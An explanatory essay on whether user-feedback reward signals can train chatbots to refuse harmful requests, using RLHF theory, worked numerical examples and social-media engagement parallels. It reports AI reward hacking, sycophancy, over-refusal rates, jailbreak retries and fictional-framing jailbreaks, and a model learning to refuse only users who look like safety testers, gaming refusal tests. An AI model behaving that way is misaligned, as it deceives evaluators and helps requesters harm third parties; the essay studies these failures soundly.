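# Can engagement-derived reward signals teach chatbots to refuse harmful requests?

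## User feedback as a training signal, and what refusal is

Companies that run chatbots record how users react to them. A user can press a thumbs up or a heart under an answer, send another message, complain, or close the window and come back the next day. Some companies turn these records into a score and train their chatbots to raise it. An engagement-derived signal is any measure of how users react to a chatbot, or keep using it, that a company uses to train the chatbot or to choose between versions of it. The same companies also train their chatbots to refuse some requests, such as a request for help with stalking someone. The two kinds of training can conflict, because people who ask for something harmful usually want to get it.

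### What counts as a refusal

A request is harmful if fulfilling it would help someone hurt themselves or other people. For example, a user might ask how to read a partner's private messages without the partner noticing. In a refusal, the chatbot declines to give what the user asked for, with or without an explanation or an alternative. Here, it might say that it can't help with secret monitoring and offer to help plan a conversation about trust instead.

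Partial compliance lies between a refusal and a full answer. The chatbot answers in general terms but leaves out details that someone could use to do harm. For example, it might say that monitoring apps exist and that installing one secretly is often illegal, without explaining how to install one. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a real request for the exact current, battery and wiring needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge, which could be used in a licensed firework display or a bomb. An older model, o3, gave the numbers. GPT-5 withheld them, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit template with the values left blank.

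These outcomes can be hard to tell apart because a chatbot sometimes announces a refusal and then answers anyway. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies a response by what it delivers. The researchers sent 200 harmful prompts from 14 categories to 16 models, which complied fully 17% of the time and partially 4% of the time. Their definition of partial compliance is somewhat broader and covers any response that delivers a recognisable part of the task. They also sorted refusals by the reason given: none, lack of ability, company policy, or the wrongness of the request. Most of the models relied mainly on the last reason, which blames the user. A user who presses thumbs down may therefore be rating the lecture as much as the decision to refuse.

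Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a suspicious user might ask for a scene from a novel in which a detective explains, step by step, how he got into his wife's phone.

### One prompt through the training loop

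Developers first train a model to predict text and then to imitate a broad set of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses to prompts, each response gets a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training in much the same way. Researchers call the chatbot in this setting a policy, meaning a rule that gives every possible response a probability. People can't rate responses fast enough for this training, so a reward model, a second model that predicts how a response would be rated, does much of the rating.

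Suppose the chatbot writes four responses to the prompt about the partner's messages. The invented scores below come from two hypothetical reward models, one trained on ratings from people who send such requests and the other on ratings from paid annotators who follow safety guidelines.

| Response | Score, users' ratings | Distance from average (0.45) | Score, annotators' ratings | Distance from average (0.50) |
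|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps for installing a hidden monitoring app | 0.8 | +0.35 | 0.1 | −0.40 |
| General remarks on such apps and the law | 0.6 | +0.15 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A one-line refusal | 0.1 | −0.35 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A refusal that offers help with a conversation | 0.3 | −0.15 | 0.9 | +0.40 |

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a common update rule. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, used a variant of it on the chatbot characters that Meta runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. GRPO compares each score with the group's average, then makes responses above the average a little more likely and those below it a little less likely. After many rounds on many prompts, the chatbot in the users' column would give the steps, while the chatbot in the annotators' column would decline and offer something better. The loop differs between the columns only in who rates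 the responses. Whether real users rate like the imaginary ones is an empirical question.

The loop can only reward responses the chatbot writes. If all four responses had been instructions, there would have been no refusal to reinforce, even if the raters would have liked one. Developers also usually subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting from the starting model, which slows both the gain and the loss of behaviors.

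How a developer builds the reward model depends on the kind of rating. Annotators typically see two responses and pick the better one. The standard way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that a rater prefers response *a* to response *b* at σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If *a* scores one point higher than *b*, the model predicts that raters will prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Ordinary users usually see only one response, which they can mark with a heart, so the developer trains a classifier to predict the probability that they will and uses that probability as the score.

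User signals can also shape a chatbot in other ways. A developer can have the chatbot write many answers, keep those the reward model scores highest, and train the chatbot to imitate them. The developer can also run an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions of the product, and release the version that people use more.

### What each signal records and misses

Thumbs are explicit feedback, meaning that users give them deliberately. A thumbs down shows that a user disliked an answer but not why, so a justified refusal and a factual error can get the same rating. Most answers get no rating. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, give the rarity of explicit ratings as a reason to look at mouse movements and gaze instead. Nie and colleagues found that users often skip the thumbs up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question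 and give it to the concrete answer that follows, so a model trained on thumbs favours long answers over useful questions. Some raters are also careless or out to cause trouble. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), which drew on 94,428 thumbs from ordinary users, tested a filter that excluded people whose ratings disagreed too often with a model's.

Heart reactions are deliberate as well, and rarer still. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, reports them on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. A heart signals warmth, but a missing heart means almost nothing because nearly every good answer goes without one. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with clicks, copies and skips. Such data contain no definite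 negatives, and some responses are more likely than others to draw reactions, regardless of quality.

Training on hearts also produced a harmless example of reward hacking, which means raising the training score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Users often give hearts to friendly goodbyes, and a chatbot that Han and colleagues trained heavily on hearts began to close conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!" when the user wasn't leaving. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests, such as assuring a nervous poet that a clumsy first draft is ready for a publisher. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) classifies sycophancy as a form of reward hacking in which the user's approval is the score.

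Developers can also infer feedback from what users do, without asking for a rating. The simplest form of this implicit feedback is whether the user sends another message. Nie and colleagues counted a conversation as continued if the user wrote again within ten minutes, and took this as a sign that the answer was engaging and satisfactory. It often is, but a user who writes again to complain counts the same as one who is enjoying the conversation. Kireyev (2026) points out in *RAW* that a user who keeps retrying a refused request does too. The measure also treats a perfect answer as a failure if the user then leaves.

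The wording of the user's next message is more informative, if it is read correctly. Users rephrase the request, point out a mistake, supply a correction or ask for something that was missing. They seldom offer praise; *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports 9 cases in 300 conversations. Developers need software to read such messages in bulk, and the software makes many errors. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), GPT-4o-mini sorted every follow-up in a set of conversations into praise, complaint or neither, and agreed with the human labels 55% of the time. Politeness makes errors more likely. In a small experiment with synthetic reactions, reported in *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a language model mistook about half of the polite complaints and sarcastic remarks for approval, although it had written them itself.

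Retention, the share of users who come back after a given time, is the closest of these measures to what earns a company money. Han and colleagues counted a user as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. A return visit can't be traced to any one answer, and people come back out of habit, loneliness or need as well as satisfaction. Companies therefore tend to train on quicker signals that correlate with retention. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to return, but this correlation doesn't show that more hearts would cause users to return.

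### Where refusal training usually comes from

Developers have mostly used judgments from people other than users to teach chatbots to refuse. Some of these judgments come from paid annotators, who compare responses to deliberately dangerous prompts and mark the responses that break the guidelines. A reward model trained on their labels produces a safety reward, a separate score for avoiding harmful output. Han and colleagues used a safety reward alongside their heart score, in part because they knew that users tend not to reward refusals, even appropriate ones.

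Reward signals can also come from written rules. In the method that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, the reward penalises any response that breaks the company's safety policy, more heavily for worse breaches, and scores the remaining responses for helpfulness. A refusal can therefore score well if it includes an explanation and a safe alternative. A language model can also judge responses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists such AI feedback among the main reward sources in current training, along with human feedback and automatic checks of the kind that work for mathematics and code. Written rules can shape the training examples too. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for its model Claude, and according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, Claude uses the document to produce synthetic training data.

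None of these judges is neutral. Annotators follow a company's guidelines, and cautious guidelines lead to over-refusal. But the judges didn't send the request, and they gain nothing from the answer.

### The requester is also the judge

User feedback comes from the person who sent the request, not from anyone the answer might harm. The jealous user can give the installation steps a thumbs up, while the partner doesn't know the conversation took place.

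A recent method makes this unusually explicit. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train a model directly on what users write next, with no rating at all. They show the model the user's follow-up, recompute how probable its original answer would have been in the light of it, and move the model towards the revised probabilities. Under idealised assumptions about users and models, they show that

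log [π(y | x, o) / π(y | x)] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where x is the conversation so far, y the answer, o the follow-up, π the model's probability, r the user's own hidden valuation of the answer and Z a normalising term. Training of this kind can then be read as maximising r. For a request to fix a spreadsheet, that is just what one would want. For the request about the messages, r is high for the installation steps, and nothing in the formula stands for the partner.

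Having mostly decent users doesn't obviously help, because they don't send the harmful requests and so don't rate the answers to them. Their ratings affect those answers only if the reward model generalizes from harmless conversations. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) addresses the wider problem, using the term "alignment externalities" for the losses and gains to individuals when a company deploys the model that feedback training produces instead of the one that would be best for overall welfare. The partner is a clear candidate for a loss. A person who asks for help with hurting themselves is an odder case, because the victim can rate the answer but does so before the harm happens.

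There is some direct evidence that people who make harmful requests reward chatbots for complying. In two large collections of chat logs, Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than random ones. Reading through the examples, they saw users praising the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused, and some jailbreakers using praise to encourage it to go further. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the difference in toxicity was small. Refusals also made up less than 3% of responses, and the rate was about the same whether users had praised, complained or done neither.

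### Three meanings of "teach"

Whether such a signal can teach refusal depends on what "teach" means, and people who disagree about it may be answering different questions.

Teaching a chatbot to refuse can mean creating refusal in a model that currently complies. A developer starts with a model that explains how to read a partner's messages, trains it on users' reactions alone, and ends up with one that declines. This can happen only if the model sometimes writes a refusal by chance and that refusal scores better than the answer.

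Teaching a chatbot to refuse can mean preserving refusal it has already learned from annotators or written rules. In this case, the developer adds users' reactions as a training signal to make the model friendlier or more useful. This signal doesn't have to favour refusal, but it must be weak enough, or well enough balanced by a safety reward, that the model keeps refusing harmful requests.

It can also mean showing where refusal is unnecessary. Users are well placed to notice when a chatbot won't explain how to kill a frozen program, and their complaints could help a developer find the mistake. But the jealous user complains too, so someone or something has to separate the two complaints. At Meta, Nie and colleagues gave part of that job to annotators, who looked at samples of real conversations and flagged refusals of harmless requests. Over 15 versions of the model, false refusals on user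 traffic fell from over 20% to under 5%. Because annotators and a language model acting as judge determined which refusals were false, the result is weak evidence of what thumbs or hearts could have done alone.

A fall in a chatbot's overall refusal rate is therefore an improvement only if the lost refusals were for harmless requests, such as those about frozen programs, rather than harmful ones, such as those about the partner's phone. To show which, a study has to report refusal rates for harmless and harmful requests separately.

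## What theory predicts when the requester is also the judge

In the simplest theory of reward training, users' ratings make a chatbot more likely to refuse a request if the people who send that request rate refusals higher than answers, and less likely if they rate them lower. The theory also predicts the refusal rate at which training should settle. Real training only approximates the theory's assumptions, but we can use it to estimate how many senders would have to welcome a refusal for the chatbot to learn to refuse, and how much other training signals would have to add to their ratings.

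### How ratings change the odds of refusing

Write π₀(y | x) for the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, π(y | x) for the trained model's probability, and r(x, y) for the score. Developers usually look for the π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over the responses that π produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The constant β sets the price of drifting.

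To find the solution, define

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r and substituting the result turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy, and each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β).

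Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it on their own, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret it as a belief update, with the starting model as the prior and the scores as the evidence. They also show that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same formula to scores from both human preferences and automatic correctness checks.

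To get from single responses to refusal, add up the new probabilities of all refusals, do the same for all compliant answers, and divide. Z cancels. If every refusal of the prompt scores r_R and every compliant answer scores r_C, then

odds of refusing after training = odds before × exp(Δ/β), with Δ = r_R − r_C

If the reward model predicts the average rating, Δ is the mean rating of refusals minus the mean rating of compliance on that prompt.

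Suppose that 80% of the people who ask how to read a partner's messages rate compliance 1 and refusal 0, while the other 20% do the reverse. Refusals average 0.2 and answers 0.8, so Δ is −0.6. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of refusing by exp(−6), or about 0.0025. A model that refused 99% of the time starts at odds of 99 to 1 and ends at about 0.25 to 1, which is a refusal rate of about 20%. The result depends heavily on β and on how firmly the model refused at the start:

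| Refusal rate before training | After, β = 0.05 | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.2 | After, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0006% | 0.2% | 5% | 23% |
| 99% | 0.06% | 20% | 83% | 97% |
| 99.99% | 6% | 96% | 99.8% | 99.97% |

A large β preserves refusal, but it also limits everything else the developer hoped to gain from the ratings. The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores. If users give hearts to one message in a thousand, the scores differ by thousandths, which would barely change a model at β = 0.1 unless the developer multiplied the scores by a thousand.

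Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a more general version that lets scores vary among refusals and among answers. They wrote it for sycophancy, but the algebra holds for any behavior that a response either shows or doesn't. The change in the refusal rate is then

p_R p_C (m_R − m_C) / Z

where p_R and p_C are the starting probabilities of refusing and complying, and m_R and m_C are the averages of exp(r/β) within each kind of response. Shapira and colleagues point out that the product p_R p_C is close to zero when the starting model is nearly certain of its behavior, which effectively removes the shift. "Nearly certain" has to be taken strictly, though. In the example the product is only 0.0099, and the refusal rate still falls by 79 points.

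The general version also shows where the simple one can mislead, because exp(r/β) grows so fast that a few very high scores can outweigh the mean. Suppose all refusals score 0.5, while nine in ten answers score 0.3 and the tenth scores 1. Refusals have the higher mean, yet at β = 0.1 training lowers the refusal rate from 99% to 87% because it makes the rare high-scoring answers much more likely. The same effect could raise the refusal rate if the chatbot occasionally wrote a refusal so useful that the jealous user preferred it to the instructions.

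There is some evidence that the sign of the gap predicts whether selecting for reward makes a behavior more or less common. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user states or hints at a mistaken belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the top-scoring response from a larger set of candidates made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. They tested agreement, not refusal, and selected among candidate responses instead of training a model.

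### The break-even share

Suppose a share q of a prompt's senders rate a refusal 1 and an answer 0, and the rest do the reverse. The average rating of a refusal minus that of an answer is then Δ = q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which is positive only if more than half of the senders want a refusal.

Teaching a model to refuse takes more support from senders than keeping it refusing. With β = 0.1, a model that starts out refusing 1% of the time reaches 50% only if about 73% of senders want a refusal. A model that starts at 99% stays above 95% if at least about 42% want one, because the drift penalty offsets a mildly negative signal. We can't derive the real share, q, from theory, but it could easily be far below half, since decent users mostly don't send such requests.

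These shares apply when everyone votes equally often. If the people who want refusals vote more, the signal favors refusal only once they vote more than (1 − q)/q times as often as the other senders. That threshold is four times as often when q is 20% and 19 times when q is 5%.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system in which some types of interaction drew feedback more than 28 times as often as others, so a factor of four is plausible. Raw ratings put that system's quality at 34%, against a corrected estimate of 83%. Usually, however, dissatisfied users vote more than satisfied ones, and this can't reverse the sign of Δ because it applies to refusals and answers alike. If dissatisfied users vote four times as often in the example, the mean rating of refusals falls from 0.2 to 0.06 and that of answers from 0.8 to 0.5. Δ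 shrinks to −0.44, and the model ends up refusing about 55% of the time instead of 20%. This gives some accidental protection, which a developer would remove by correcting the ratings for unequal voting, normally a good practice.

A developer can deliberately offset this with a safety reward. A bonus of 0.6 for refusing this prompt cancels the reward gap between answering and refusing, so the model keeps refusing 99% of the time. A bonus of 0.44 would keep refusals above 95%. If the model started out complying 99% of the time, bringing it to 99% refusal would take a bonus of about 1.52. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that don't let an unwanted behavior grow, the one closest to what training would otherwise have produced comes from the smallest penalty that prevents the growth. Their formula for that penalty also gives 0.6 here if scores don't vary among answers or among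 refusals.

The difficulty is in applying the bonus to the right responses. A bonus that balances one prompt is too small for another where 95% of senders want the answer and Δ is −0.9. Detection matters even more. Suppose the safety reward overlooks one compliant answer in a hundred, perhaps because it presents the steps as fiction. In the starting model such answers make up 0.01% of responses to the prompt. After training with the 0.6 bonus they make up about 4%, because they keep the users' full approval and lose nothing for safety. (A hard limit on harmful output, as opposed to a weighted sum of rewards, would need the same detector.)

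### When the model can tell who wants a refusal

So far the model has treated all senders of a prompt alike. But chatbots usually see more than one sentence, and earlier messages may reveal whether a user is furious with a partner or testing a product for a newspaper. If the chatbot can separate the two groups perfectly, Δ is +1 for the people who want a refusal and −1 for the people who want the answer. With β = 0.1 and a starting refusal rate of 99%, the chatbot ends up refusing practically all of the first group's requests and 0.4% of the second's.

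The overall refusal rate is then about 20%, almost the same as when the model couldn't tell users apart, but every refusal now goes to someone who didn't want the instructions anyway. The model could even get a perfect score on a refusal test written like a safety researcher's messages. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of targeting in simulations where only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies.

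Training on user ratings can weaken refusals even when most senders want them and the cues to what each sender wants are imperfect. Suppose 60% of senders want a refusal, so pooled ratings would preserve it. Suppose also that a cue, such as an angry tone, appears in 80% of messages from people who want the answer and 20% of messages from people who don't. Among messages with the cue, only 27% of senders want a refusal, and the refusal rate for those messages falls from 99% to 51%.

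Developers could also use the same information to drop trolls' votes before training. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studied chatbots that learn from a mixture of helpful users and trolls. Methods that judged users across many examples worked best in most settings, because trolls misbehave repeatedly. Dropping votes this way would do less about the jealous user, who may rate recipes and spreadsheets sensibly all year and send one harmful request.

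### Ways the sign could turn positive

Some people send harmful requests hoping for a refusal. A parent trying out an app before giving it to a child might ask how to hide self-harm and be relieved when the chatbot declines. On notorious prompts, such as a bare request for bomb instructions, testers could conceivably outnumber people who want the answer. But refusal is least in doubt on these prompts, and more specific, disguised requests are more likely to come from people who mean them. Some testers also want the chatbot to comply. Those who collect jailbreaks are pleased when one works, and Williams and colleagues list deliberate steering towards harmful behavior among the reasons user feedback is unreliable.

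Regret looks at first like a more promising reason for users to favor refusal. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a user as an impulsive system and a reflective one. The reflective system decides whether to stay on a platform only when the next item doesn't interest the impulsive system. When the impulsive system plays a part, people stay longer than they would choose to on reflection, so long sessions are a less reliable sign of satisfaction than they would be without it. By analogy, a jealous user might give a response a thumbs up at night and wish the next morning that the chatbot had refused.

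Regret helps only if it changes the ratings. A user who got the instructions may later regret them, but one who was refused never finds out what the refusal prevented. Regret therefore lowers the rating of answers without raising the rating of refusals. In the 80/20 example, more than three quarters of the satisfied users would have to change their minds and their ratings before Δ turned positive.

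Chat data suggest that users' regret sometimes lowers their ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Claude in which the chatbot might distort users' beliefs or take over their decisions. Users gave these conversations more thumbs up than usual. Approval fell below the norm when users had acted on the chatbot's advice, as when they sent a message it had drafted and immediately regretted it. Approval didn't fall below the norm when users had acted on a false belief that the chatbot had confirmed, and most of those users kept believing it. Users seem to feel regret only when they notice a bad outcome and blame the chatbot for it. A user who successfully reads a partner's messages may not notice any bad outcome.

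Requesters should be more likely to regret a harmful request when they would bear the harm themselves. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, who rated the long-term psychological effects of refusals more favourably than the short-term effects (4.07 against 3.49). Only 13 of the users had met a refusal while seeking support, so many of these ratings were guesses about how it would feel. The difference suggests that people may come to see a refusal more favourably over time, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down given immediately after the refusal would record only the short-term effect.

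Harmful output that nobody asked for, such as a cruel remark in the middle of a homework session, might also drive users away. This would lower retention, and user feedback may well teach a chatbot to avoid such output. A user who asked for a harmful answer and got it has, if anything, a reason to come back. Other users might leave after reading about the harmful answer in the news, but an A/B test would miss this because users of both versions read the same news.

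Refusals can also raise the reward for a bad reason when the signal is continued conversation, since retries count as engagement. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots to write stories, found that 17% of the sensitive prompts that followed a refusal were resends of an earlier prompt, against 8% of those that followed another response. For the average user, about 36% of the resends got past the refusal. In chat logs from 15 models, Kireyev found one case in which refusals seemed to increase further messages, and traced it to users who kept retrying. A developer who trained on such a signal might get more refusals. But people also retry harmless requests, so the model would learn to refuse in whatever way keeps people trying, whether they ask about a frozen program or a partner's phone.

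It is harder to predict what a reward model will learn about refusals from harmless conversations. If users like honesty, tact and concern for other people when they ask about a difficult colleague, the model may score a tactful refusal well when someone asks about spying. But ordinary users also have harmless requests refused, which they presumably dislike, so the model could just as easily learn to score refusals low. The theory doesn't predict which will happen, because its formula takes the scores as given.

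### When the model always refuses

If a model always refuses a request, users never rate a compliant answer to it, so the reward model has to predict how they would have rated one. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) analyses this problem for systems that learn from their own logs, such as search engines and voice assistants. It identifies three approaches: ruling out actions the old system never took, extrapolating their rewards from other data, or restricting how the new policy may behave. Reward models extrapolate by default, whereas ruling out unseen answers would keep the chatbot refusing.

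Such guesses are unreliable. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on data like their training data, and found that they diverged on other data. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that averaging several reward models doesn't fully solve the problem, because they share some errors. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse by changing what the chatbot writes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that accurate prediction on the old responses doesn't guarantee good behavior once the chatbot produces new ones. If the chatbot already refuses harmful requests, overrating compliance is also a more serious error than underrating it, because only overrating can train the chatbot to stop refusing.

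The formula for π* describes where training ends but not how long it takes, so it leaves out one protection that an always-refusing model has. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected update for a prompt is close to zero if the model's responses all earn about the same reward. If a model refuses 99% of the time and writes four responses per prompt, all four will be refusals in 96% of cases, leaving no answer to reinforce. At a 99.99% refusal rate, an answer appears in only about one case in 2,500. Refusal can therefore last a long time under a reward signal that favors answering, because the model rarely tries anything else.

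Deployed models are often less consistent than that. Kireyev's method of measuring reactions to refusals depends on the same model sometimes refusing a prompt and sometimes answering a nearly identical one. The largest logs contained hundreds of such pairs, including some with identical prompts. When a model is inconsistent in this way, developers can compare real ratings of refusals and answers, and training has answers to reinforce.

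### Pooling raters with different aims

The calculations so far assume that the reward model predicts average ratings, which suits thumbs and hearts. If users choose between two responses instead, a developer will probably fit the Bradley–Terry model, which can give a different result. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when the choices depend on "hidden context", which is information that affects people's judgments but isn't available to the reward model. An example would be whether a rater wants to spy on a partner or protect people from spying.

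The Bradley–Terry scores then provably rank responses by their Borda count, a voting rule in which a response's score is its average chance of beating the other responses. Least-squares regression on ratings, by contrast, recovers each response's mean rating.

Ratings and comparisons can favour different responses when some people care more than others. Suppose 60% of senders slightly prefer the instructions, valuing them at 0.6 and a refusal at 0.5, while 40% strongly prefer the refusal, valuing it at 1 and the instructions at 0. The refusal has the higher mean, 0.7 against 0.36, so training on ratings would favour it. But the instructions win 60% of comparisons, so training on comparisons would favour them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also warn that giving extreme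 preferences more weight could be dangerous. For example, a small group desperate for harmful answers could outweigh a majority that mildly prefers refusals.

Borda counts also depend on which other responses are in the comparison. Suppose 60% of senders rank full instructions first, general remarks second and refusal last, while 40% rank general remarks first, refusal second and instructions last. The instructions win 60% of their comparisons. The general remarks win 40% against the instructions and all of them against refusal, an average of 70%, so they rank first although most people prefer the instructions. Refusal comes last with 20%. Pooling can therefore produce partial compliance as a compromise. It can also encourage strategic voting, because people sometimes get a better result under a Borda count by misreporting their preferences.

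*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the average benefit users get from a trained model with the best achievable average. In the worst case, the shortfall under standard preference training grows exponentially with how sharply people's choices reflect their preferences, and it can be unlimited if developers choose the pairs for comparison in certain ways. The worst case is much milder without the penalty for drifting from the starting model. An alternative called Nash learning, which looks for a policy that does well in comparisons against any other policy, has a far better guarantee.

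Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of mixed aims on a dataset of paired chatbot responses in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained reward models on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels, or both. They gave each model pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful, and counted how often it scored the harmful response higher. They also trained reward models that predict a range of possible scores for each response, and tried a cautious rule of judging each response by the bottom 1% of its range.

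| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy at judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, predicting a range, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, predicting a range, judged by the bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Pooling the labels gave a result between the two extremes, as expected if each group outvotes the other on some prompts. The cautious rule more than halved the failures without reducing accuracy. The score ranges were wide where the two aims conflicted, so the rule gave lower scores to answers that were helpful but harmful. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) later reused the jailbreak test to compare another method with this one.

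The experiment tested only reward models, all built on Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and didn't train a chatbot on their scores. In the original data, the harmlessness raters mostly saw provocative prompts and the helpfulness raters mostly saw ordinary ones, so the prompt indicated which aim applied, and the reward model scored responses accordingly. To hide this context, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data with the opposite aim. When GPT-3.5 used the same aim as the original raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time. The 25.1% therefore shows what can happen when nothing in the prompt reveals the raters' aim. Pooling did less damage in the original data.

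None of the raters had sent the requests for their own use, either. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that reward models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also judge the responses, because those people favour answers that match their own beliefs. The cautious rule would probably help little when requesters give the ratings. In the 80/20 example, the worst ratings of the answer and of the refusal are both 0, so judging each by its bottom 1% produces a tie. The rule worked in the experiment because half of the labels came from raters instructed to object to harm.

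## What social media platforms learned from optimising engagement

Social media companies trained software on users' reactions long before chatbot companies did. They use clicks, likes, comments and viewing time to decide which posts each person sees. They also have to hide some posts, but there seems to be no published case of them using ordinary engagement signals to do this successfully. Instead, they relied on written rules, trained raters and classifiers (programs that sort posts into categories). Users' complaints and survey answers also helped. Platforms often lost some engagement by hiding posts, at least at first. In a few long tests, though, people ended up using a platform more after it cut back on things that had drawn clicks.

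### How a feed uses engagement

*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes how a platform builds a feed. The platform starts with the posts that a user could see, removes clearly illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images, then picks candidates from the rest and ranks them. Because removal is a separate step, a post that the platform has identified as illegal stays out of the feed even if its predicted engagement is high.

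To rank the candidates, the platform predicts how likely the user is to like, share or comment on each one, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a workshop with people from seven large platforms and note that the full formula often has hundreds of other terms. Some of these are quality scores, which come from paid raters, from classifiers trained on the raters' labels, or from simple rules.

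Ranking feeds by engagement increases use, as companies intend. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment from 2023 in which moving people from a chronological to an algorithmic feed increased their engagement. It also shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction, which engagement measures would not have detected.

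### Engagement near the line

Cunningham and colleagues quote a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that people engage more with a post as it gets close to what the company bans, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it. Packt Hub's account of the note adds that this held wherever Facebook drew the line. Engagement therefore carried information about harm, but it rose as posts approached the line, whereas a reward that discourages harm would need to fall.

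Facebook chose to reduce the distribution of borderline posts. It couldn't identify them by popularity alone, since wedding photos are popular too, so it needed another way to tell how close a post came to breaking its rules. Facebook's *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (2018) calls AI that proactively flags possible problems the single most important improvement in enforcing the company's policies.

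People from other platforms also told the workshop that quality scores and engagement often moved in opposite directions. Several participants found the conflict strongest for posts about politics and health. An internal Facebook analysis from 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be low quality on the company's own scoring system.

Some experiments seem to contradict this. In the 2020 test of chronological feeds, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, which might suggest that engagement ranking had been filtering those sources out. But the ordinary feeds in that test used quality scores as well as engagement, and the quality scores may have done the filtering.

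Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula, introduced in 2018 after a decline in engagement, shows how much a post's score depends on the weight given to each type of engagement. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* gives the point values as 1 for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction and 30 for a significant comment. Suppose that for every 1,000 viewers, a cake recipe drew 120 likes and 2 significant comments, while a post insulting immigrants drew 20 likes, 40 angry emoji reactions and 8 significant comments. The recipe would score 180 points and the insult 460.

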